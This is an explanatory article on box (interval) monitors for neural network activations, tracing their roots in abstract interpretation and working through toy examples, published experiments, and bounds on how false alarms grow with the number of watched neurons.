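# Interval and box abstractions for monitoring neural network activations, and their limits when many neurons are watched

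## Intervals in program analysis and in neural networks

A box monitor is a simple safety check that runs beside a neural network. Its builder runs the network on familiar kinds of data and records the lowest and highest values of a chosen set of its internal units, or neurons. For every new input, the monitor compares each chosen neuron's value with its recorded range and warns if any value falls outside. The check is useful because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even an input that belongs to none of them. A network trained to tell ten digits apart will label a picture of a shoe as a digit, often with great confidence. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks on handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the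 network gave some digit a probability of 0.95 or more.

Two groups developed the box monitor independently at about the same time. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) wanted to detect inputs from classes the network had not been trained on, while a team around Chih-Hong Cheng needed the ranges for a proof about a network's safety. Both groups came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, where intervals had been a standard tool for forty years.

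The method is easy to explain and takes little computation, but it runs into difficulties when it monitors many neurons at once. Each extra range adds another chance of a warning about a harmless input, yet the ranges do not limit which values may occur together. The problem with combinations predates these monitors and is easiest to see in a program with two variables.

### Replacing a set of values by a simpler one

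A programmer may want to know, before running a program, whether an array index can go past the end of the array. Test runs answer this only for the inputs tried, and no algorithm can compute the exact set of reachable values for every program. Abstract interpretation instead uses a simpler set, called an over-approximation, which contains every reachable value and possibly others. If this set contains no index past the end of the array, the program cannot reach one.

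Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the theory of abstract interpretation while in Grenoble. In *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot (2024) recalls that Radhia Cousot attended a summer school in 1973 where Edsger Dijkstra showed how to prove programs correct with invariants, facts that hold every time execution reaches a given point. She wanted to calculate the invariants instead of inventing them as Dijkstra did, and she began with intervals to keep the calculation feasible. They published the interval analysis in 1976 and the general theory a year later.

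In the interval domain each variable gets a lower and an upper bound, and the analysis computes with these bounds in place of the values. Cousot's own example is a loop that counts up to some large number m:

```
i = 1
while (i < m)  i = i + 1
```

On entry, i lies in [1, 1]. One pass through the loop adds the value 2, so the interval becomes [1, 2], and another pass makes it [1, 3]. Continuing this way would take about as many steps as running the program. The Cousots therefore introduced widening, which replaces a bound that keeps moving with its extreme value, in this case max_int, the largest integer the machine can hold. The interval becomes [1, max_int], which covers every run and which no further pass can enlarge. The loop ends only when i is at least m, so the analysis gives [m, max_int] as the interval for i after the loop.

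That is true but weak, since i always equals m when the loop ends. One more pass recovers the lost precision. The body runs only while i is below m, so i lies in [1, m − 1] there. Adding one gives [2, m], and including the starting value gives [1, m]. The only value in that range that ends the loop is m.

Every result along the way was correct, including the weak one. In general, whatever abstract interpretation derives holds in all actual runs, but it misses some true properties. According to the *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants*, the avionics, car and space industries routinely use tools of this kind. A correct result can still be too weak to be useful. In *Static and dynamic analysis*, Ernst (2003) gives the example of a function that returns the absolute value of its argument, for which a conservative analysis might report only that the result is non-negative, or merely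 that it is a number.

### What an interval leaves out

Let x be any number in [0, 1], and let the program set y = x. What is x − y? To subtract one interval from another, the analysis tries the four combinations of endpoints and keeps the lowest and the highest result, a rule that Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, state for the arithmetic inside neural networks. Here the four combinations are

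0 − 0 = 0,  0 − 1 = −1,  1 − 0 = 1,  1 − 1 = 0,

so the analysis puts x − y in [−1, 1]. The right answer is 0.

The subtraction gives the narrowest interval that is safe when we know only that x and y each lie between 0 and 1. Precision was lost one step earlier, when "y equals x" became "y lies in [0, 1]". The possible pairs (x, y) form the diagonal of a square, but the two intervals describe the whole square. The square is an example of a box, or hyperrectangle, which is a set with one interval per variable and no constraint that links the variables. Cousot calls any description that drops the relations between variables in this way a Cartesian abstraction.

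Loops produce the same effect even without an assignment such as y = x. In a lecture-course example from *(Non-Relational) Numerical Abstract Domains* (Miné, 2012), X starts between 0 and 10 and Y starts at 100. The loop lowers X by 1 and raises Y by 10 for as long as X is not negative. At the top of the loop body, X lies in [0, 10] and Y in [100, 200], and neither interval could be tighter. But Y reaches 200 only when X has fallen from 10 to 0, so the box includes a corner, X = 10 and Y = 200, that no run produces.

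This looseness makes a program analyser warn about bugs that cannot happen. If the programmer needs x − y to stay below 0.5, the tool must report a possible violation because its interval for x − y is [−1, 1]. Cousot's introduction to the theory, *Abstract Interpretation*, calls such a report a false alarm. An oversized box has the opposite effect in a monitor, which accepts any behaviour inside the box and so warns too rarely. Relational abstractions, which also constrain combinations such as the difference x − y, remove some of the excess but require more computation.

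### From variables to neurons

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of the previous layer as its input. The values that a layer's neurons produce for one network input form the layer's activation vector. If the layer has d neurons, this vector is a point in d-dimensional space, and a box in that space needs d intervals, one for each neuron.

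Henzinger and colleagues explain their monitor on a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a hidden layer of two neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(−0.2 x₁ + 0.8 x₂)
n₂ = ReLU(0.3 x₁ + 0.6 x₂)

Four of their training inputs belong to the same class, and these are the activation vectors that they produce:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activation vector (n₁, n₂) |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.30, 0.45) |
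| (0.5, 0.6) | (0.38, 0.51) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.48) |
| (0.2, 0.7) | (0.52, 0.48) |

The tightest box around the four vectors allows n₁ from 0.30 to 0.52 and n₂ from 0.45 to 0.51. This box serves as a runtime monitor, a component that runs beside the network and warns when the network's internal behaviour looks different from its behaviour on known data. The monitor checks the activation vector of one layer, called the watched layer. A new input (0.3, 0.7) gives the vector (0.50, 0.51), which lies just inside the box, so the monitor accepts it. The input (0.2, 0.3) gives (0.20, 0.24). Both values are below their ranges, so the monitor warns, even though the network assigns this input to the same class as the four in the table.

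A monitor can raise a false alarm, which is a warning on an input it should have accepted, or it can miss an input it should have warned about. Much of the research tests whether monitors catch out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs, which are of a kind not represented in the training data, though Cheng and colleagues admit that the term's definition in machine learning is ambiguous. They also point out that monitoring the network's internal activity is useful because the correct answer is not available during operation. For example, a camera in a moving car supplies a picture but no list of the pedestrians actually present. False alarms and misses can therefore be counted only in tests on data with known labels.

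### Propagated boxes and fitted boxes

The box in the toy example came from four recorded vectors. Another method produces a box for the same two neurons, but with a different guarantee.

The smallest box around the four training inputs contains all inputs with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. Interval arithmetic bounds the value of each neuron in the layer over this box. The neuron n₁ is lowest at (0.5, 0.5) and highest at (0.2, 0.7), so its interval is [0.30, 0.52]. The neuron n₂ has its extremes at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7), so its interval is [0.36, 0.57].

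This is a propagated box, which contains the activation vector of every input in the stated set, tested or not. Hwang and colleagues describe the main use of such boxes as proving networks robust. Such a proof needs limits on the network's output that hold for every small disturbance of an input, and interval analysis supplies them. The box again includes some excess. No single input gives n₁ = 0.52 and n₂ = 0.57, because one value requires x₁ = 0.2 and the other requires x₁ = 0.5. The excess tends to grow as the intervals pass through further layers.

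The box around the four recorded vectors is a fitted box, and its interval for n₂, [0.45, 0.51], is much narrower than [0.36, 0.57]. The input (0.5, 0.7) yields n₂ = 0.57, so the fitted box rejects it. Each of its coordinates occurs in the training data, but the two never occur together. If inputs in this region count as normal, the rejection is a false alarm, even though the monitor was built correctly.

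Propagated and fitted boxes are easy to confuse because both are over-approximations. A propagated box over-approximates the network's behaviour on a whole set of inputs, while a fitted box over-approximates a finite list of recorded vectors. Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor never rejects an input used to build it, which follows directly because the box is constructed to enclose the vectors recorded from those inputs. This does not guarantee that the monitor will accept a new normal input.

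They do make a stronger claim about converged boxes, which are boxes that no further input of a known class would enlarge. A converged box accepts every correctly classified input, and all its warnings are genuine. But no finite set of recordings can show that a box has converged. They simulated convergence by fitting the boxes to the test images as well, and the false alarms on those images disappeared, as the guarantee for recorded inputs requires. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they judged the data too scarce for the boxes to converge sufficiently.

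Propagation gives much more than a fitted box does, but it needs a stated set of inputs to start from, such as every picture within a small disturbance of a given one. Nobody has written down the set of every highway scene that a car may meet in a form that a computer can propagate. Cheng and colleagues observe that the domain in which a system should operate is often given only implicitly, by the data that its engineers collected. The fitted box uses that data as the description of the domain, enclosing all the neuron values it produces without assuming any particular distribution.

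Like interval analysis, a fitted box also ignores how values depend on each other. If two neurons took equal values on every recorded input, ranging from 0 to 1, the fitted box is the full square from the x − y example. The monitor would then accept a new input that drives one neuron to 0 and the other to 1, although nothing like it occurs in the data. A fitted box can therefore reject new normal inputs while accepting odd combinations of values.

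### Invariants guessed from test runs

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) presents Daikon, a software engineering tool that runs a program, examines the values the program computes and reports the properties that held throughout. One property it looks for is a range, a ≤ x ≤ b. Daikon would produce a fitted box if it reported only ranges, with neurons as the variables and training inputs as the test runs.

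*Likely program invariants* (Ernst, 1999), a set of slides, shows a tool's output for a short loop that adds up the N elements of an array. After 1,107 samples, the tool reports that N lies between 7 and 13 and that every element lies between −100 and 100. These ranges describe the tests. The loop would also work on fourteen elements, but no test had tried it. The tool also reports that the running total equals the sum of the elements visited so far, which is a fact about the program. It lists both kinds of statement together, and the recorded values alone are not enough to distinguish them.

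Daikon's invariants are called "likely" for this reason. Ernst's thesis, *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants*, states that the quality of the output depends partly on how comprehensive the tests are. Daikon also leaves out properties that lack statistical justification. A plain fitted box has no such filter, so one unusual image in the training data can permanently set a bound. Daikon can also report relations between variables, which a box omits by design. And a programmer can reject the range from 7 to 13 as an accident of the tests, which is hard to do with the bounds of a neuron whose meaning nobody knows.

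### The cost of a box

Boxes take little memory and computation. A box for d neurons consists of 2d numbers, however much data it was built from. To add a recorded vector, the builder compares each of its d values with two bounds and moves a bound where necessary, so the time grows in proportion to d for each sample and to d × m for m samples. The builder can then discard the vector. Checking a new input requires comparing d values with their bounds, and the network has already computed those values.

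On the handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues monitored 283 neurons across four layers. Storing an interval for each neuron takes two bounds, or 566 numbers in total. Building the boxes took 7.6 seconds on average, after a slower step that grouped the training vectors. Monitoring 10,000 test images took 2.1 seconds on a laptop, about a fifth of a millisecond per image. The 283 neurons form 39,903 pairs, so a description that constrained every pair would have to store and check at least one constraint for each.

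## Building a box monitor from recorded activations

The toy monitor watched one layer and had one box for one class. A real classifier has many layers and classes, and the vectors of a single class often fall into separate groups. To handle this, Henzinger and colleagues choose which layers to watch, run the trained network on its training data and keep the activation vectors of the inputs it classifies correctly. They sort these vectors by class, divide each class into clusters of nearby vectors and fit a box around each cluster. At run time, the monitor checks the boxes of the class the network predicts and warns if none of them contains the new vector.

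Building the monitor does not change the network. It requires only access to the network's activations and a set of labelled inputs, usually the network's training data.

### Choosing the layers

Henzinger and colleagues watch layers close to the output. They assume that these layers hold high-level information, with values that are similar within a class and different between classes. Boxes need both properties to work well. If the vectors of one class were widely scattered, their box would be large and accept almost anything. If two classes produced similar vectors, an input of one could pass as the other. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, had already chosen late layers for much the same reason, though their monitor records only whether each neuron is on or off.

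Later experiments with other kinds of detector partly support the choice. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compared the layers of seven types of image network. The final layer was the best single layer for most of them, and early layers did poorly. Combining three to six well-chosen layers gave the largest gains, but adding more could worsen results, and the best combination differed between datasets. On one network, with the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, their method of choosing layers cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 42% to 31%, averaged over four datasets. On one of the four, the scene collection SUN, the share rose from 37% to 46%.

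The best layer also depends on what makes an input unfamiliar. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector that breaks a layer's activity into separate features using auxiliary networks. Adding earlier layers helped on every dataset. Textures and corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while artistic renderings of familiar objects were easiest to detect in the final one. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) looks for unfamiliar objects in road scenes pixel by pixel, and reports the best results from layers 16 and 21 of a 24-layer network. The final layer was less informative, and layers 1, 6 and 12 were too close to the raw image.

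These results may not carry over to boxes. In the 2026 experiments, one of the rival detectors did not improve with the extra layers, so the benefit depends on both the detector and the network. Late layers are a sensible starting point, but a builder has to try several layers on data with known labels. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that the published methods largely leave open which layer to monitor.

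The builder must also decide which neurons to watch within a layer. Henzinger and colleagues watch all of them, although they expect that only some matter for any given class. The on-off monitor of 2018 could handle only about 200 neurons, so Cheng and colleagues offered a way to choose which ones to watch. They calculated how strongly the output for a class responds to a small change in each neuron and kept the neurons with the largest effect. For the stop sign in a traffic-sign network, they kept a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. A box has no such limit. Watching fewer neurons still makes false alarms less likely, but the monitor then misses anything that shows up only in the neurons left out.

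### Recording, sorting and clustering

The builder leaves out training inputs that the network misclassifies, because filing them under either class can weaken the monitor. Suppose the network labels a handwritten 4 as a 9. If the builder files its vector under 4, the box for 4 may stretch towards the region where the network normally sees nines. If the builder files it under 9, the monitor will accept a mistake it should catch. Henzinger and colleagues do not consider the decision crucial for detecting new classes, but leaving out these inputs reduced the number of misses in their experiments.

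Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, fit one set of boxes to correctly classified inputs and another to misclassified ones, instead of discarding the misclassified inputs. The monitor accepts a vector that lies only in the first set, returns "uncertain" for a vector in both sets, and rejects everything else. If the two sets overlap heavily, the boxes may be too coarse, or the network may not separate its right answers from its wrong ones at that layer. This method requires building and storing a second set of boxes, and the surrounding system must handle a third verdict.

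The next step is to sort the vectors by class. Let A be the class in the earlier toy example, whose box is [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. The toy network has a second class, B, with five training inputs that produce the vectors

(0.02, 0.33),  (0.04, 0.30),  (0, 0.27),  (0, 0.30),  (0, 0.39).

The box for B is therefore [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues built their version of the monitor with a single box around all the vectors instead. For the nine vectors here, that box would be [0, 0.52] × [0.27, 0.51], about seven times the combined area of the two class boxes. Most of the extra area lies between the classes, where there are no training vectors. A single box is simpler and needs no class labels, but it cannot be used to check whether a vector fits the predicted class.

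Even within one class, a box can be mostly empty. If half the vectors lie near one corner and half near the opposite corner, the box also covers the space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group the vectors of each class with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. They raise k until another cluster brings little improvement. Clustering is optional, and in the toy example each class has one cluster. On real data, they found that clustering could improve precision substantially.

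The last step before deployment is to fit a box to each cluster, which gives a list of boxes for every class.

### Checking new inputs

The monitor needs the network's prediction before it can choose which boxes to check. The toy network computes one score for each class from the two hidden neurons, using output weights that Henzinger and colleagues give in their slides:

score for A = 1.1 n₁ + 0.2 n₂
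score for B = 0.1 n₁ + 0.8 n₂

The higher score wins, so the network predicts A whenever n₁ is greater than 0.6 n₂. Here are five new inputs, the first two of which appeared in the earlier example:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activation vector (n₁, n₂) | Predicted class | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0.50, 0.51) | A | accepts |
| (0.2, 0.3) | (0.20, 0.24) | A | warns |
| (0.15, 0.68) | (0.514, 0.453) | A | accepts |
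| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.20, 0.42) | B | warns |
| (0.625, 0.533) | (0.301, 0.507) | B | warns |

The input (0.15, 0.68) falls in an unsupported corner, a corner of a box where no recorded vector lies. Its n₁ value is near the top of class A's range for n₁, and its n₂ value is near the bottom of the range for n₂. No training input in class A combined an n₁ above 0.40 with an n₂ below 0.48. The monitor still accepts the vector because it checks each neuron separately and both values are within range.

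The input (0.6, 0.4) shows the benefit of separate class boxes. Its vector lies in the gap between A and B, so the monitor warns, whereas a single box around all the training data would have accepted it.

The vector for (0.625, 0.533) lies inside the box for A, but the network predicts B by a narrow margin. The monitor checks the vector only against the boxes for B and warns because it is far outside them. A monitor that accepted any vector inside any box would have missed this. The same rule helps with new classes, because a vector from an unknown kind of input may land in the box of a known class, but the monitor accepts it only if the network also predicts that class.

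### The enlargement score

A plain box gives only a yes or a no, although a vector just beyond an edge may be harmless and a vector far outside is more likely to mean trouble. Henzinger and colleagues measure the difference by asking how much the box would have to grow to contain the vector. For neuron i, let cᵢ be the centre of its interval and hᵢ its half-width, which is half the distance between the bounds. The enlargement score of a vector v is

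s(v) = maxᵢ ( |vᵢ − cᵢ| / hᵢ ) − 1.

The fraction measures each neuron's distance from the centre in units of that neuron's half-width. The score depends on the largest fraction, since a single neuron outside its range is enough for a warning. A score of zero means the vector is on the border of the box, a negative score means it is inside, and a score of 0.09 means every half-width must grow by 9% before the box contains it.

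The box for A has its centre at (0.41, 0.48) and half-widths of 0.11 and 0.03. For the vector (0.20, 0.24), the two fractions are 0.21/0.11, or about 1.9, and 0.24/0.03, which is 8. The second neuron has the larger fraction, so the score is 8 − 1 = 7. The vector in the unsupported corner scores about −0.05, which does not indicate that it is unusual. If a class has several boxes, the monitor uses the lowest score, because one box is enough to accept the vector.

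Henzinger and colleagues describe the same quantity geometrically. They draw a line from the centre of the box through the vector and compare the vector's distance from the centre with the distance at which the line leaves the box. The line leaves the box where the first neuron reaches its bound. That neuron has the largest fraction, so the ratio of the two distances equals that fraction.

Dividing by the half-width matters because neurons work on different scales. In straight-line distance, the vector (0.41, 0.57) is 0.09 from the centre of A's box, closer than the recorded vector (0.52, 0.48) at 0.11. But the first is three half-widths from the centre in n₂, while the second is on the box's border. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) found straight-line distance unsuitable for this reason.

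They replaced the yes-or-no box with a distance almost identical to the enlargement score. It leaves out the "minus 1", so warnings start above 1, and it measures from the average of the cluster instead of the middle of the box. Measuring from the average can make the monitor warn about its own training inputs. In class A, the average of n₁ over the four vectors is 0.40, so the recorded value 0.52 is 0.12 away. Dividing by the half-width of 0.11 gives about 1.09, which would trigger a warning. The monitor can correct such errors later by raising the threshold for the class when a person marks a warning as false and too many recent warnings have been wrong.

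The score also helps diagnose false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues distinguish vectors just outside a box from vectors far outside it. In the first case the box is too tight, and enlarging it slightly helps. Vectors far outside indicate that the training data lack whole kinds of normal input. More data is the better remedy for these, because a box large enough to reach them would also include much else.

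### Neurons with zero-width intervals

The enlargement score is undefined when a neuron has the same value in every vector of a cluster, because the box's half-width for that neuron is zero and the formula divides by it. Wu and colleagues observed that this happens often in boxes fitted to clusters. One obvious cause is ReLU, which can leave a neuron at exactly zero for an entire cluster.

Clustering can create the problem in the toy network. Suppose the builder splits class B into two clusters, one with the three vectors where n₁ is zero and one with the other two. The first cluster's box is [0, 0] × [0.27, 0.39], and the second's is [0.02, 0.04] × [0.30, 0.33]. A new input (0.8, 0.21) gives the vector (0.008, 0.366), and the network predicts B. The original box for B would accept this vector, but both smaller boxes reject it.

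An absolute margin repairs the first box, but a percentage enlargement does not, since 9% of zero is zero. If the builder moves every bound outwards by 0.01, the interval for n₁ becomes [−0.01, 0.01] and the box accepts the vector. The score is also defined again, because the half-width is now 0.01. Cheng's team included a small margin of this kind, written δ, in its definition of the box.

Choosing one margin for every neuron is difficult because 0.01 is large for a neuron that ranges from 0 to 0.04 but negligible for one that ranges from 0 to 10. A builder can instead set each neuron's margin as a fraction of its range over all classes, with a small fixed minimum for neurons that never change.

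### Watching several layers

To watch more than one layer, the builder can give each layer its own monitor and accept an input only if all of them accept it, or join the layers' vectors into one long vector and build a single monitor for that. Henzinger and colleagues chose separate monitors. They acknowledge that the joined version is more precise because it captures how the layers vary together. But they think these relationships matter less in a network whose layers build on one another, and clustering becomes harder as vectors grow longer.

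The two designs differ only when a class has several clusters. With one box per class, both require every neuron to stay within its range, so they accept the same inputs. With several clusters, separate monitors accept more inputs. Suppose people write the digit 7 with or without a crossbar, and each style forms its own cluster in both of two watched layers. Separate monitors would accept an input that looks like a plain 7 in one layer and a crossed 7 in the next, even if no training image behaved that way. A joined monitor with one box for each style would reject it.

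In the version with separate monitors, adding a layer can add warnings but never cancel them. The new layer may catch an input that the other layers missed, or it may raise a false alarm. Averaging scores across layers, as Meza De la Jara and colleagues did, can instead let a normal-looking result in one layer hide an abnormal one in another.

### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their monitor. The first is that it always accepts an input used to build it. This assumes that the network still computes the same values as it did during recording, which is no longer true if the network has been retrained or runs with any randomness. It also assumes that the builder has not since shrunk the boxes to make the monitor stricter, as the method allows.

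The guarantee covers only the inputs that the builder recorded. Misclassified training inputs were not used to build the boxes, so they may well trigger a warning. On the benchmarks, the networks classified 98% to 99% of their training images correctly, so the guarantee leaves out 1% to 2% of the training data.

The second proposition is the earlier claim that every warning from converged boxes is genuine. If an input belonged to the predicted class but its vector lay outside the boxes, adding that vector would enlarge a box, which contradicts the assumption that the boxes had stopped growing.

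This assumption is strong because it covers every input of the known classes that might arrive, including rare and badly photographed ones. It also requires the clusters to stay fixed. If the builder reclusters after adding data, a large box may split into two smaller ones, and the monitor may reject vectors it used to accept.

A warning is genuine in this sense if the network's answer is wrong, even when the input comes from a known class that the network has confused with another. The proposition does not limit how many wrong answers the monitor misses. For example, a box that contains every possible vector has stopped growing and gives no false warnings, but it never gives any warnings at all, so it misses every wrong answer.

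### The original experiments

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on four collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). To imitate unknown inputs, they trained each network on only some of the classes and tested it on images from all of them. They began with two known classes and added more until only one remained unknown. They used two network designs, with 8,280 and 77,884 hidden neurons, and monitored only a small fraction of them.

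The times below are averages on a laptop. The first two are for the whole training set and the last is for the whole test set, which has 12,630 images for the traffic sign dataset and 10,000 for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Watched neurons | Clustering | Fitting boxes | Checking test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 283 | 158.8 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 602 | 198.1 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s |
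| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 826 | 168.1 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s |
| GTSRB | 43 | 84 | 6.1 s | 1.32 s | 9.2 s |

Checking an image took less than a millisecond on every dataset. Clustering took up nearly all the time needed to build the monitor, about 95% in the case of the handwritten digits. In their slides, Henzinger and colleagues name clustering as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks and suggest an algorithm that processes the data as they arrive.

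The monitor detected many images from the unknown classes, but its count of correct warnings also included ordinary mistakes on known classes. Henzinger and colleagues treated a warning as correct whenever the network's answer was wrong, which it always was for an image from an unknown class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on test images of the known classes ranged from 71% to 95%, depending on how many classes the network had learned, so some of the correct warnings were for familiar images that the network had misclassified. Catching those mistakes is useful, but it is a different task from recognising images from new classes.

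The number of watched layers mattered most when the network was trained on few classes. The experiments on handwritten digits covered every combination of the last three hidden layers. Adding layers necessarily produced more warnings, and most of the additional ones were correct. The last layer alone was precise enough when there were many known classes, but no single layer matched the combination when there were few. A network trained to separate only two digits may not need to keep other differences between images in its last layer, which would explain why earlier layers helped.

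They also tested enlargement on a network trained on only five of the ten digits. Widening all the boxes by 9% removed every false alarm on the test images, meaning that no correctly classified test image had an enlargement score above about 0.09. The widened boxes also accept any image of an unknown digit that scores below that level, so the monitor may miss some unknown digits it would otherwise have detected. Because the 9% figure comes from these same test images, it does not measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on new ones.

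Widening every neuron's interval by 9% enlarges the box by more than 9%. In the toy example, the box's area grows by 19%. For a box over 40 neurons, each with an interval of non-zero width, the volume grows by a factor of 1.09⁴⁰, or about 31.

The box monitor did less well in later tests. Lukina and colleagues compared it with their adjustable distance on five datasets, starting with networks trained on about half the classes and retraining them as labelled examples of new classes came in. On the handwritten digits, 60% of the box monitor's warnings were correct, against 81% for the adjustable distance. On the clothing images, 54% were correct, against 74% for the adjustable distance and 50% for a monitor that warned at random. The box monitor beat the adjustable distance only on the traffic signs, by 70% to 67%. Retraining on few examples made the networks less accurate on the new classes,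 which Lukina and colleagues expected to lower every monitor's precision.

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three types of monitor, one of which watched hidden layers, on 79 datasets. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Their tests included noise, damaged images, gradual changes in the data and deliberately misleading inputs, which is a much wider range of problems than classes held out from the same image dataset.

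## Setting the false-alarm rate when many neurons are watched

A fitted box raises some false alarms even when nothing is wrong with the data or the network, because the next normal input can always be a little more extreme than the recorded ones. Henzinger and colleagues removed such alarms on one set of test images by widening the boxes by 9%, but they needed those same images to choose the 9%. A builder can estimate the false-alarm rate in advance from the number of neurons the monitor watches and the number of inputs used to fit the box.

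### Counting extreme values

Take a single neuron and the m values it produced on the recorded inputs. Suppose that the recorded inputs and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. Suppose also that no two values are equal. The new value is then equally likely to hold any of the m + 1 ranks, and it lies outside the fitted interval only if it is the largest or the smallest:

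chance of leaving one neuron's range = 2/(m + 1).

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. With 99 recorded values, the next normal value falls outside the interval 2% of the time.

A box over d neurons gives a false alarm when at least one of them leaves its range. The chance of that cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

false-alarm rate ≤ 2d/(m + 1).

If the neurons vary independently, the new input passes all d checks with probability ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^d, and the rate is exactly

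1 − ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^d.

The table applies both formulas to three boxes. The first is like a box for one class of handwritten digits, with about 6,000 training images and a last hidden layer of 40 neurons. The second is like a box for one class of traffic signs, and the third is like one for a wide layer in a larger network. The last column gives the number of inputs needed to bring 2d/(m + 1) down to 1%.

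| Watched neurons | Recorded inputs | Upper limit on the rate | Rate if neurons are independent | Inputs needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,000 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 7,999 |
| 84 | 1,000 | 16.8% | 15.5% | 16,799 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 81.9% | 55.9% | 819,199 |

A monitor with the third box would reject more than half of all normal inputs if its neurons were independent. Even with independent neurons, a 1% false-alarm rate would require about 815,000 inputs of data, only slightly fewer than without independence.

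Real neurons are not independent, and this affects the false-alarm rate. We can calculate the effect by pooling the new vector with the m recorded vectors. The new vector lies outside the box exactly when it holds at least one extreme, meaning the pool's highest or lowest value for some neuron. Every vector in the pool is equally likely to be the new one, so the false-alarm rate is the average number of vectors that hold an extreme, divided by m + 1. There are 2d extremes, but one vector may hold several. The rate is 2/(m + 1) if all the neurons rise and fall together, because two vectors then hold all the extremes, and it rises to 2d/(m + 1) if every extreme belongs to a different vector.

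A builder can make this count from the recorded data without knowing how the neurons depend on each other. In class A of the toy network, every recorded vector except (0.40, 0.48) holds an extreme. If we leave out each of the four vectors in turn and fit a box to the other three, the box rejects the left-out vector in three cases out of four. On real data, the share of vectors that hold an extreme estimates the box's false-alarm rate.

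ReLU roughly halves the upper limit. A ReLU neuron cannot go below zero, so once it has been zero on a recorded input, no new input can cross its lower bound. If every neuron has been zero on at least one recorded input, the limit becomes d/(m + 1), which is still 41% for the widest layer in the table. A neuron that is zero on all the recorded inputs has the interval [0, 0], so a normal input that activates it causes a false alarm. The chance that a new normal input does this is again at most 1/(m + 1).

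Builders usually fit the box to the network's training data, but training has adjusted the network to those inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks of Henzinger and colleagues, for example, were less accurate on test images than on training images. If activations spread more widely on new images than on training images, the real false-alarm rate can exceed the limit. Fitting the box to images not used in training avoids this problem.

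### Why the box keeps growing

Every warning is guaranteed to be genuine only if the box has converged, meaning that no further normal input would enlarge it. The ranking argument explains why a box over many neurons rarely converges. The i-th recorded value of a neuron is a new maximum with probability 1/i and a new minimum with the same probability. Summed over the inputs from m to 2m, these probabilities give an expected 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, bound changes per neuron.

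With 84 neurons, the bounds move about 116 times in total each time the amount of data doubles. Going from one million inputs to two million produces as many moves as going from 1,000 to 2,000, because each new input is less likely to move a bound but each doubling adds more inputs. If a neuron's values have a firm limit, the moves become tiny and the box has converged for practical purposes, but if the values have a long tail, the bounds can keep moving by noticeable amounts.

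### From an average rate to a guarantee for one box

The rate 2/(m + 1) is an average over all the recordings a builder might have made, and one particular recording can give a higher rate. With a single neuron and 199 recorded inputs, the average rate is 1%, but about 41% of such intervals have a true rate above 1%, and 9% have a rate above 2%. A builder who deploys only one monitor may want a guarantee for that monitor.

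*Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (Livni, 2021) analyzes a similar problem for a rectangle in the plane. The learner must work out what counts as a medium build from examples of people's weight and height, assuming that a medium build means a range of weights and a range of heights. The learner draws the tightest rectangle around the positive examples, and the builder of a box monitor fits a box in the same way.

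The proof marks off a strip along each of the four sides of the true rectangle, just wide enough for a new example to fall in it with probability ε/4. If every strip contains at least one sample, the fitted rectangle reaches into all four strips, and the part it leaves out has probability at most ε. A given strip stays empty after m independent samples with probability (1 − ε/4)^m, which is less than e^(−εm/4). The chance that any of the four stays empty is less than four times that. Requiring this chance to be no more than δ gives

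m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

A box over d neurons has 2d sides, so the same argument with 2d strips gives

m ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ).

With this many samples, the builder can be at least 1 − δ confident that the box's false-alarm rate is no higher than ε. For a rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives about 59,000 inputs for 40 neurons, 136,000 for 84 and 9.8 million for 4,096. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer inputs are sometimes enough. If thousands of neurons vary independently, intervals that are wide by chance largely offset those that are narrow by chance, and the false-alarm rate of the whole box stays close to its average.

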